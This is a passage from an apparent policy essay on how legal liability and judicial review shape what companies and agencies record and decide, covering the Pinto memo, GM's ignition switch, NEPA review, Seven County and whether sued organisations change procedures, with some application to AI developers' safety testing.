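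He thinks strict liability makes the problem worse in this respect, because evidence of causation is more dangerous to a developer when causation alone is enough to make it pay. Strict liability helps in another respect, because the plaintiff's compensation no longer depends on what the developer knew. A memo showing that knowledge could still lead to punitive damages and a larger award for pain and suffering. Plaintiffs who don't have to prove fault also have less reason to search the company's files, so candid records would be somewhat safer to keep, but the public would learn less from lawsuits.

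### What jurors make of a risk analysis

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested whether jurors punish companies for analyzing risk in writing. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service an account of a car accident in which the carmaker had decided against a safety improvement. In some versions, the company had first weighed the cost of the improvement against the harm it would prevent, and in others it had done no analysis. The versions with an analysis also differed in how much the company thought it was worth spending to save a life.

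Participants were more likely to award punitive damages when the company had done an analysis, even if it had followed the methods that government agencies use. Awards were larger when the company had placed a higher value on lives, even though a higher value means that the company took safety more seriously. Participants seem to have used that figure as a starting point for the award.

In his published reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun writes that after the Ford Pinto controversy, it is unsurprising that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost. Mock jurors did so again in a follow-up by Viscusi (2002), although the size of the award depended on how lawyers presented the analysis at trial. A company that kept candid records might do better before a judge, because a sample of state judges in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment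 of Risk by the Courts* made fewer mistakes about risk and damages than the jurors did.

Respondents in the 2000 experiment answered a survey alone, whereas jurors deliberate, but deliberation may not help the company. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews some twenty experiments and reports that awards became larger and more variable when jurors decided together. A more serious limitation is that the carmaker in the 2000 experiment always declined the improvement. The experiment is good evidence that it is risky to write down that a precaution costs too much, but it doesn't show how jurors would treat a company that ran a test, found a flaw and fixed it.

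### The Pinto memo

In 1972, a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind on a California freeway. The driver died, and Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, suffered severe burns. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. In the popular version, Ford had calculated that letting Pinto owners burn was cheaper than spending $11 a car on a safer fuel tank.

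Ford wrote a memo comparing the $137.5 million cost of a design change with $49.6 million in benefits, valuing each death at $200,000. Gary Schwartz's *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) showed that Ford prepared the memo because the federal car-safety regulator was considering a new rule, and that it concerned fires in rollovers rather than rear-end crashes. The memo wasn't specifically about the Pinto, and its cost figure covered changes to 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each.

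Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, writes that the plaintiffs used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous. But according to Schwartz, the trial judge refused to admit it in support of punitive damages. The jury did hear about Ford's own crash tests, in which prototypes leaked fuel after low-speed impacts. The appeals court upheld the punitive damages partly because managers knew about these results and about inexpensive ways to improve the design. The case therefore illustrates how testing can hurt a company that ignores the results, although the famous memo had little to do with it.

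Other carmakers had similar experiences. In 1973, an engineer named Edward Ivey estimated that preventing every fuel-fed fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car to General Motors (GM). Lawyers later used his memo in a case about six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, and in 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge soon cut the award to about $1.1 billion. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over a door latch, which Viscusi notes would have cost 50 cents a car to improve, plus $100,000 for tooling. An appeals court threw out that award. But managers deciding what to put in writing may well remember the original awards.

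### GM's list of words to avoid

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars could slip out of the "run" position, cutting the power and possibly stopping the airbags from inflating. GM attributed 13 deaths to the switch, but by January 2015 its settlement administrator had accepted 50 death claims. The company estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, and did not begin one until 2014.

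GM gave employees a confidential memo listing words to keep out of reports and presentations. The memo later became an exhibit to GM's settlement with the regulator. Some of the words were lurid, such as "deathtrap" and "you're toast", but the list also included "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety". Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed that GM's lawyers didn't want any.

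Viscusi thinks fear of lawsuits probably helped produce this culture, but he admits that nobody has established the link. Fear of the regulator is another plausible explanation. A carmaker must report a defect within five days of deciding that it affects safety, so an employee who wrote "safety defect" might have triggered that deadline. GM's staff had instead classed the switch as a customer "convenience" issue.

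GM might have been better off with blunter language, because employees who can't call something a safety problem will find it hard to persuade their managers to fix it. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $9.1 million, so even on GM's count of 13 deaths, a timely recall would have been worth $118 million, more than the recall was estimated to cost. GM's recalls in 2014, which went far beyond this switch, cost it $4.1 billion.

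### Keeping records out of court

A company that does keep records can try to withhold them from plaintiffs. Lawyer–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Since the Supreme Court decided *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), it has covered what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers for that purpose. A developer might therefore have its lawyers commission any test that could produce damaging results.

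Commissioning safety tests through lawyers to keep the results privileged offers limited protection. Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, and it may not apply to a document that the company would have needed anyway. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach at the bank. Lawyers had commissioned the report, but the bank would have wanted much the same document for business reasons. A developer would have similar trouble protecting a test that it needed to decide on a release. Privilege also makes a record less useful for safety, because sharing it with an outside reviewer may forfeit the protection.

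Companies can also delete records on a schedule, which is usually legal until they have reason to expect a lawsuit. They must then preserve whatever is relevant. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order measures to repair the damage from lost electronic records. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of them, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the contents were unfavourable, or even enter judgment against the company. In 2023, a federal judge in California found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which disappeared after 24 hours by default, during litigation over its app store. The judge let jurors infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google, which lost the case to Epic Games.

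Oral decisions are harder for courts to regulate, since a court can't punish a company for losing minutes that nobody took. Lawyers can question the people who were in the room, but the answers may come years later. The company is also at a disadvantage, because it has no minutes to show the jury.

### Rules against deliberate ignorance

A manufacturer that never tested its product can't simply plead that it didn't know of the danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and required them to test in proportion to the danger. This duty gives manufacturers less reason to avoid testing, but a plaintiff who relies on it still has to prove causation, and Wagner thinks most claims over untested chemicals fail on that point.

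Developers may also worry that fixing a flaw will look like an admission. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence or a defect, though they may use them for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the company denies it. California's equivalent does not cover strict products liability, so a plaintiff bringing that kind of claim might be able to tell the jury that a developer retrained its chatbot after a death. Many federal courts also exclude only evidence of the repair itself and admit evidence of the investigation that led to it. Developers can therefore patch a model fairly safely, but they take more legal risk if they record why it needed patching.

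Some companies have asked courts to protect "self-critical analysis", meaning candid internal reviews of their own mistakes, from disclosure. A federal judge accepted a version of this protection for a hospital's staff reviews in 1970, but appeals courts have generally been unwilling to extend it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have strong reasons to carry them out anyway, above all to avoid lawsuits. Viscusi doubts that the threat of lawsuits has this effect and wants legal protection for companies' risk analyses. Such protection could also hide the best evidence of a reckless decision from the people it injured.

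### Ramakrishnan's four penalties

Ramakrishnan lists four ways in which legislatures could make ignorance more expensive:

1. A developer that loses a tort case owes extra damages if it did not discover and disclose the harm, or did not take reasonable steps to do so.
2. It owes extra damages if it did not hire competent, independent outsiders to investigate risks of that kind periodically.
3. If it tortiously causes a catastrophe without having hired such outsiders, its officers and directors are personally liable.
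4. If it tortiously causes a catastrophe after skipping a precaution that a comparable developer used, and the omission is a plausible cause, the company faces penalties or extra damages and its leaders may have to pay as well.

All of these depend on somebody first proving that the developer tortiously caused harm, which ignorance makes difficult. For example, if a developer has a 90% chance of having to pay compensation when it discloses an incident and a 10% chance when it hides the incident, then hiding it is cheaper unless the extra damages for failing to disclose are more than eight times the compensation.

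The penalty for not hiring outside investigators seems more promising, because a court can easily check whether the developer hired any. The investigators' independence is harder to judge. Ramakrishnan points out that many of the organisations that test models rely on developers for access, and that former employees of the leading developers founded these organisations and make up most of their staff. Personal liability would worry directors even if the company couldn't pay for the harm, although insurance might weaken the effect. The penalty for skipping a precaution that a competitor takes makes causation slightly easier to prove, but it would also encourage developers to copy precautions that don't suit their own models.

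He doubts any of these changes would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, and to authorize outsiders to check that they do it properly before anyone gets hurt. This addresses deliberate ignorance better, because a developer that avoided testing would be breaking the law even if nobody could prove its model had injured anyone.

### When writing things down is the better bet

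Even without new laws, a company isn't always safest when it writes nothing down. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that plaintiffs can treat a company's grand statement about best practice as a promise it broke. She still advises companies to adopt realistic policies and follow them. She expects risk assessments, testing protocols and version histories to matter when the parties argue about what was foreseeable and what caused the harm. Good audit trails may also help settle some causation disputes before expensive discovery.

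The value of a test depends heavily on what the developer would do with a bad result. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million in harm. If the developer doesn't test for it, the victims would have a 30% chance of winning a lawsuit, so the developer's expected liability is $3 million. A $400,000 test would have an 80% chance of finding the flaw if it exists.

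If the developer could and would fix the flaw for $10 million, testing reduces its total expected cost to $1.8 million, including the risk that the test misses something. If it would release the model without fixing the flaw, testing raises its expected cost to $15.4 million, assuming that victims with the test report would win 90% of the time and that punitive damages would double the award.

Now suppose the only fix costs $40 million. Testing and fixing would cost the developer $4.2 million in expectation, so it would prefer not to test. It would test only if the fix cost less than $25 million, although a fix costing several times as much would still cost less than the harm. If the victims could win 80% of the time without the developer's test report, the threshold would rise to $75 million.

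A developer is better off testing and keeping the results when victims could probably prove their case anyway, perhaps from chat logs or the testimony of former employees, and when a jury would see the lack of a test as careless. The fix also has to be affordable, and the people who receive the results need the authority to delay a release. Developers are most tempted to stay ignorant when the harm is hard to trace and the only real fix is to give up a profitable model. Whatever a test finds, the developer should also record its response, because a record of an unanswered warning may hurt it more in court than having no record.

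## What has judicial review done to the way public agencies decide?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, people harmed by a US federal agency's decision can ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful and adequately reasoned. The judge looks mainly at the reasons the agency gave when it decided and the documents it had at the time, so an agency usually can't defend itself with witnesses alone, as a company can if its witnesses are convincing. An agency that loses normally pays no damages, but it may have to decide again, which can delay a policy or construction project for years. Agencies have faced judicial review for decades, so there is plenty of evidence about how it has changed what they write and do.

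### Reasons and records

The rule that courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). While a utility company was reorganising, its managers bought preferred stock in it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert that stock on the same terms as other investors. The SEC said it was applying principles that courts had developed for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the refusal. The SEC's lawyers had a better argument, based on the agency's expertise, but the Court did not consider it because the SEC had not relied on it when it decided. The SEC then reconsidered, reached the same result and gave the better reasons itself, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

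The rule that courts review an agency's decision on the documents it had before it at the time comes from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), which concerned a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis. Congress had barred the Secretary of Transportation from funding roads through parks if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary approved the road without explaining why there was none, and the government later defended him with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that affidavits couldn't replace the administrative record. If that record didn't explain the decision, the trial judge could make the officials testify. Officials who had written formal findings when they decided would seldom have to testify, which gave agencies a practical reason to write them.

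These rules don't guarantee that the written reasons are the real ones. Agencies compile their own records, and courts usually let them leave out internal drafts and staff advice. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court sent the decision back because the evidence showed he had decided first and looked for a reason afterwards. Some of that evidence came from documents and testimony outside the original record, which judges rarely allow plaintiffs to obtain.

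### Airbags and seatbelts

The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The U.S. Supreme Court gave the leading explanation of those words in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983). An agency must look at the relevant data and connect the facts it finds to the choice it makes. A decision is normally arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to count as expert judgment. Lawyers often call this "hard look" review.

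The case concerned a 1977 rule that required new cars to have "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. Carmakers could install either airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected 60% of new cars to have airbags and the rest automatic belts, and estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But by 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of their cars, and most of these belts would be easy to detach. NHTSA concluded that many drivers would detach them permanently. The rule would cost about $1 billion to implement and might save few lives, so the agency repealed it. Insurance companies sued.

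The Court first objected, unanimously, that NHTSA had not written one sentence about requiring airbags. The agency still considered airbags effective, so requiring them was the obvious alternative if detachable belts didn't work. Lawyers for the car industry suggested reasons for rejecting that option, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but under *Chenery* the Court could not accept reasons that the agency had not given.

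NHTSA had also dismissed automatic belts that couldn't be detached. It grouped them with the ignition interlock, an unpopular device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up, and worried that people would fear being trapped after a crash. But in 1978 it had approved a belt of this kind from General Motors after concluding that people could get out easily. The Court held that the agency could change its mind if it explained why.

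The justices disagreed about the detachable belts. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA thought these drivers were unusual, partly because their cars had interlocks, and the Court accepted that this was a question for the agency's experts. But five justices faulted NHTSA for not considering that a manual belt requires effort on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. Many of the 20% to 50% of motorists who already wore belts some of the time might therefore leave an automatic belt attached. The other four justices thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model".

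The justices compared NHTSA's conclusion with the agency's own earlier findings and looked for missing steps, so they didn't have to know whether airbags work. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws the general lesson that courts can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the evidence, even when they can't judge whether it reached the right answer. The justices could review the airbag decision this way because NHTSA had left a long written record, including about 60 rulemaking notices.

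The insurers won only a reconsideration. According to a later Justice Department brief, the government responded with a new rule that phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the US population passed seatbelt laws, but the states fell short. Judicial review probably brought passive restraints into cars sooner, but Congress made the final choice when it required airbags in 1991.

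### The environmental impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, applies the same idea to decisions that could damage the environment. Before a federal agency builds, funds or approves a project with significant environmental effects, it must publish an environmental impact statement. The original Act required a "detailed statement" covering:

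- the project's environmental effects, including harm that the agency couldn't avoid;
- alternatives to the project;
- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any resources that the project would commit irreversibly.

The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, and responds to them in the final version. It may then approve the project even if the statement predicts serious harm, because NEPA governs only what the agency must find out and disclose.

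NEPA doesn't mention lawsuits, and in its first year it was unclear whether anyone could enforce it. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, required an environmental report with each application, but its rules let the hearing board ignore the report unless somebody raised an environmental objection. Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, challenged these rules. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., asked what purpose the report could serve if the board could ignore it. He held that the commission had to weigh environmental costs at each important stage, whether or not anyone objected, and that courts would enforce this duty. Since then, plaintiffs have regularly used the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge agencies that skip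 an environmental impact statement or write a poor one.

The best evidence of what judicial review did inside agencies comes from Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Both had hired biologists and other environmental specialists to help write impact statements. The specialists had little formal authority over the engineers and foresters who planned projects, and some colleagues saw them as a nuisance. But they could warn that a court would reject a weak statement, so planners who wanted their projects built had to listen. Outside groups relied on the specialists' analysis to work out what to object to. Taylor concluded that the specialists' influence depended on this outside pressure.

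That is close to what Ramakrishnan expects negligence law to do for a developer's general counsel, but Taylor studied real organisations. His account explains how a paperwork requirement could change a dam or a logging plan before any judge saw it. But it rests mainly on two agencies in the early years of the law, and it doesn't measure how much environmental damage the specialists prevented.

### Length, time and lawsuits

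Impact statements have become very long. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, surveyed 656 of them in 2020. They averaged 661 pages, and only 7% met the 150-page limit, as Wedeking (2025) reports in a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, a group that favours limits on regulation. In a separate survey of statements completed between 2010 and 2018, the council found that agencies took an average of 4.5 years, and a median of 3.5, from announcing a statement to making a decision.

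These figures come from a small group of unusually large decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that fewer than 1% of decisions covered by NEPA required a full statement. Agencies handle almost all the rest with a shorter assessment or under an exemption for routine work.

In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (2020), John Ruple and Kayla Race examined 1,499 federal cases and estimated that opponents challenged about one NEPA decision in 450. The risk is much higher for big projects. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson studied 355 major energy and transport projects with impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018, and found that 28% ended up in court. The average for all decisions is a poor guide to the risk for a pipeline, because nobody would bother to challenge most of those decisions.

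Agencies usually win when their decisions are challenged in court. A 2024 study by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that wants faster permitting, covered 387 NEPA appeals decided between 2013 and 2022, and agencies won about 80% of them. Their advantage may be smaller outside NEPA. According to *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a case comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found that courts upheld about 64% of the Environmental Protection Agency and National Labor Relations Board decisions they studied.

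The threat of a lawsuit can have a substantial effect even when agencies usually win. They may win because they prepare so thoroughly, and winning can take a long time. In the Breakthrough Institute's sample, an average of 4.2 years passed between the environmental review and the end of the appeal.

Fear of lawsuits may be why the statements became so long. Dobkin (2025) writes in *NEPA Narrowed* that litigation expanded the scope of reviews, which made them slower and more expensive. Wedeking describes plaintiffs who argued that an agency had used old data, described an effect in words instead of numbers, or overlooked another alternative. An agency could lose a case over a missing analysis but almost never over an unnecessary one, so it had a clear incentive to add more. Suppose that losing would delay a project at a cost of $30 million. A $200,000 chapter that lowers the chance of losing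 by one percentage point saves $300,000 in expectation, so it is worth adding even if it is no use to the person making the decision.

But lawsuits are only one cause of length and delay. Projects have become more complicated, other environmental laws require their own studies, and the recorded time includes periods when a sponsor is redesigning a project or looking for money. No study has cleanly separated the effects of these causes.

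### The case that review goes too far

Thomas McGarity, a law professor, made the best-known case against strict judicial review in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). An agency proposing a rule can't predict which of thousands of comments a judge will find important, so it has to answer all of them and collect evidence for every answer. A rule that took years to defend is hard to revise, because the agency would need another record to justify the change. *State Farm* makes this problem worse by applying the same test to repeals. McGarity described agencies turning to informal guidance, which they could issue with far less work. He called the overall result "ossification" and also blamed the White House and Congress for requiring more and more analysis.

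NHTSA is the standard example. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst described how the agency issued dozens of safety standards in its first eight years, then largely gave up writing ambitious new ones and put its effort into recalls. They attributed this partly to how differently courts treated the two activities. NHTSA had to defend a new standard by predicting how a technology would perform in millions of cars, but it could defend a recall just by showing that a significant number of parts had already failed. In 1972, an appeals court accepted the case for passive restraints but delayed the requirement because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough.

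Mashaw and Harfst doubted that recalls did much for safety, since most accidents have nothing to do with defective parts. If they are right, judicial review led the agency to favour the work that was easiest to defend over the work that would save the most lives. The timing fits their account, but Congress also strengthened the recall programme in 1974, the same year it banned the ignition interlock after drivers complained. The interlock episode alone might have made the agency more timid.

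In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, also a law professor, disputes an assumption behind much of this law that is common among administrative lawyers: that more procedure makes agencies more legitimate and protects them from capture by industry. He argues that procedures can just as easily help industry, because companies can afford to file long comments and lawsuits and the public mostly can't. Delay also favours whoever likes things as they are. When an agency is trying to control a dangerous product, people continue to use it during every extra year of analysis.

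In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether rulemaking had slowed down. They examined the rules that the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990, while courts and presidents were adding many new requirements. They found mixed and fairly weak evidence of serious ossification. The department kept issuing large numbers of rules and finished most of them reasonably quickly.

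Richard Pierce replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that most rules are minor and attract no opposition. The Interior Department sets duck-hunting seasons every year, for example, and nobody would expect hard look review to interfere much. McGarity's argument is about the small number of rules that impose large costs on people with good lawyers. Data on completed rules also omit rules an agency never proposed because it expected to lose in court, which is what Mashaw and Harfst think happened at NHTSA. The Yackees' work is good evidence against the claim that the whole system has stalled, but much weaker evidence about the most important rules.

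### What an expensive explanation can tell a court

Judges reviewing an air-pollution rule may not understand the chemistry. In *A Costly Signaling Theory of "Hard Look" Judicial Review* (2006), the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson showed that they might still learn something from how much work the agency put into its explanation. In his model, the agency knows how valuable a policy is, but the court doesn't. A good explanation takes a lot of work, so the agency will produce one only for a policy it cares about. If the policies an agency values also tend to be the ones a court would approve of, the court can demand a thorough explanation and uphold the policies that come with one, even if it can't follow the details.

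Suppose, for example, that an agency would spend up to $10 million to issue one rule and up to $2 million to issue another. The court would approve of only the first rule, but it can't tell the two apart. If the court requires a record that costs $5 million to produce, the agency will issue only the first rule, which is the result the court wants. If the court requires a $1 million record, the agency will issue both rules. If it requires a $12 million record, the agency will ossify and issue neither.

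The same model can support hard look review or the case against it, depending on how much the court demands. It also requires the agency and the court to have similar priorities, since an agency whose leaders are determined to pass a harmful rule will also put the effort into a long explanation. Unless the analysis improves the decision, that effort produces only a signal. Taylor's specialists changed projects as well as documenting them, which suggests that the analysis sometimes does improve the decision.

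The signal would also weaken if explanations took little effort to produce. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency should tighten its ozone standard. The answer was to lower the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion, and such models can also supply plausible reasons. He argues that a court would still reject a rule based on that answer alone, because the agency would have to show that it had reviewed the health evidence, compared alternative limits and reached its own judgment. By Stephenson's reasoning, a court that wants a signal that takes effort to produce should now give less weight to well-written prose and more to studies and tests that somebody had to carry out.

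### *Seven County* and after

On May 29, 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to demand less of agencies in NEPA cases. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and published an impact statement of over 3,600 pages. Justice Sotomayor noted that about 600 of those pages were the report itself and the rest were supporting material and responses to comments. The board acknowledged in the statement that the drilling and refining made possible by the line could contribute up to 0.8% of US greenhouse gas emissions, but it did not fully analyse those effects. An appeals court had therefore cancelled the approval.

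The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent, though only four justices joined Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion. The majority held that the board could analyze only the railway and leave out separate drilling and refining projects, which it had no power to regulate. It said courts should accept an agency's choices about the length and detail of a statement if they fall within a broad range of reasonableness. It added that even a flawed statement need not stop a project unless there is reason to think a better one might have led the agency to reject it. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues would have relied on a narrower point, that the board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of what happened to the oil.

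Kavanaugh also endorses much of the case against strict judicial review. In a passage quoted in Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* (2025), he blames intrusive courts for making "litigation-averse agencies" write ever longer statements. This is the Court's view of the history, not an empirical finding. The pressure did come from lower courts, however. According to *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases that the Supreme Court has decided.

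The *Harvard Law Review* comment criticises how the Court reached this result. *Seven County* treats the adequacy of a particular statement as mostly a matter of fact and agency discretion, on which courts still defer to agencies. But the meaning of "detailed" in NEPA is a legal question, and in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) the Court had ended deference to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. Judges might therefore have been expected to decide for themselves how much detail the Act requires. The comment warns that courts can now choose how closely to examine an agency by choosing whether to call an issue a question of law or one of fact and discretion. That would make it harder for an agency to know how much to write.

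Lower courts have followed the new instructions. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed 44 decisions that applied the ruling, and agencies won more than 80% of them. The Breakthrough Institute found about the same rate for appeals before the ruling, but we can't tell from the two figures whether judges have changed how they decide, because plaintiffs may now be dropping weak cases or relying on other statutes.

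According to WilmerHale's review, courts have upheld agencies' decisions to leave other projects out of their analyses even when the agency never explained where it had drawn the line. The courts inferred the line and then deferred to it. *State Farm* lets a court uphold an unclear decision if it can reasonably make out the agency's reasoning, but inferring the line comes close to supplying the reasons that *Chenery* requires from the agency. An agency that can win this way has less need to write its reasons down. Still, a federal court in Washington State threw out a Forest Service analysis because its maps and management plan were too vague for the public to comment on. When judges find a mistake, they increasingly tell the agency to fix the analysis while leaving the approval in force.

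Congress and the White House have been loosening the rules as well. In 2023, Congress amended NEPA to limit statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, not counting appendices, and gave agencies two years to finish them. In January 2026, the Council on Environmental Quality finalized the withdrawal of its government-wide NEPA regulations, and agencies now follow their own, generally more flexible procedures.

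Another bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, would directly weaken the threat of litigation. As described in mid-November by Legal 500's *Senate Advances Bipartisan Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), the bill would give opponents 150 days to bring many challenges and generally require them to have raised the issue in detailed public comments first. Courts could usually send a faulty analysis back but not block the project. The House passed the bill 249 to 176 on December 1, according to Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). Two days later, it was awaiting President Trump's signature, according to Sweeney's *House Passes Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026).

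If fear of lawsuits made impact statements long, they should now become shorter. Researchers will struggle to tell how much of any change is due to the courts, because the page limits, the deadlines and the loss of the old regulations also tend to shorten statements. Repeating Taylor's study would be a better test. If he was right about where the specialists got their influence, planners should now find it easier to ignore them, and this could happen even at agencies whose statements look as thorough as before.

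## Do organisations that are sued change their procedures?

When a federal agency loses in court, it usually has to decide again and give better reasons. A hospital or carmaker that loses a negligence case has to pay damages, but the judge seldom orders it to do anything differently. Whether it adopts a new procedure depends mostly on how people inside the organisation respond to the case.

In an early US government inquiry, the staff of the National Commission on Product Safety (1970) investigated lawsuits over household products that allegedly had poor designs or inadequate instructions. They found no manufacturer that had changed a design or warning in direct response to a court decision. Most rotary lawnmower makers that replied said the many lawsuits over mowers hadn't affected them. But the replies were often unhelpful, and the staff heard of only one manufacturer that kept using a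 design after a court had found it defective. Others may have changed their designs before the court ruled, or for reasons they didn't connect with the case.

Later researchers looked more closely at how lawsuits lead to changed procedures. Someone has to collect the claims and look for patterns. Discovery has to reveal facts that the organisation lacked or had overlooked. Then someone with enough authority has to act. In many of the organisations that changed nothing, at least one of these steps was missing.

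### Collecting the claims

In the early 2000s, Joanna Schwartz, now a law professor at UCLA, worked as a civil rights lawyer on a class action against New York's Department of Corrections. She was shocked to learn that the officers she interviewed had no idea how many times people had sued them (WKMS, 2023). Lawyers in city attorneys' offices often handle lawsuits against officers from start to finish, and the information never reaches the department.

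Judges and scholars who expect damages to deter misconduct generally assume that police officials know enough about the lawsuits to compare the cost of misconduct with the cost of preventing it. *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (Schwartz, 2010) tested this assumption using interviews and documents, and found that officials rarely had much useful information. Some departments deliberately ignored their lawsuits. Others tried to track them, but were hampered by software problems, employees' mistakes and sabotage. Officials in these departments couldn't respond to patterns of claims that nobody had shown them.

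A small number of police departments use information from the lawsuits against them. *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) describes how they deal with the weaknesses of this information. Only some of the people whom officers mistreat sue, each side presents a biased account, and the case may end years after the incident. The departments therefore gather information at every stage of a case, compare it with other sources, and use independent auditors to interpret it. Los Angeles County, for example, hired an outside lawyer, Merrick Bobb, in the 1990s to report regularly on its Sheriff's Department, including the lawsuits against it.

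Hospitals seem to use information from lawsuits far more often than police departments do. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz (2013) interviewed 25 people, nearly all of whom worked to reduce risk and improve safety at fifteen hospitals and healthcare systems. A national association then sent her survey to its 5,251 members, mainly risk managers, whose traditional job is to handle a hospital's insurance and legal claims. She received 413 usable replies and interviewed ten of the respondents. Fewer than 5% of respondents said their hospitals "never" or "rarely" used information from lawsuits to improve safety. Schwartz concludes that over 95% of the hospitals in her study use it, compared with a small fraction of police departments.

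This figure may not be representative, because only about 8% of the association's members replied. The 95% amounts to about 390 of 413 respondents, or 7.5% of those who received the survey. If risk managers at hospitals that ignore their lawsuits were less likely to answer, the true share could be much lower. Schwartz acknowledges that her respondents chose to take part and that she had few ways to check their answers. Her sample did cover 44 states and include both for-profit and public hospitals, though it had too many large ones.

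The contrast with the police could also be partly due to her methods. She had documents as well as interviews for the police study, but for hospitals she relied on what risk managers reported about their own work. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss easily. Some of it exists because hospitals have employed risk managers since the 1970s, so someone on staff already had the job of reading every claim.

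The survey also did not measure whether hospitals changed their procedures, because a hospital that discusses a lawsuit at a safety meeting has "used" it even if nobody does anything afterwards.

### What discovery turns up

Schwartz (2015) argues in *Introspection Through Litigation* that an organisation can learn things about itself from being sued that its own systems missed. For example, doctors and nurses still fail to report many of their mistakes, so a hospital's safety staff may first learn of an injury from a patient's complaint. Lawyers then question the people involved under oath, which can bring out details that an internal report left out. Most of the hospital staff in her 2013 study said they had found this material useful.

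Discovery can bring out facts that a company's own investigators have missed, as it did with GM's faulty ignition switch. In 2010, Brooke Melton died in Georgia when her Chevrolet Cobalt crashed after losing power. GM's investigators had struggled to explain why airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer compared switches of different ages and found that the part had changed, although its part number hadn't. In April 2013, the lawyer confronted the GM engineer responsible for the switch with this evidence in a deposition. GM had approved the change in 2006, so the fact was in its files, but its investigators hadn't known about it.

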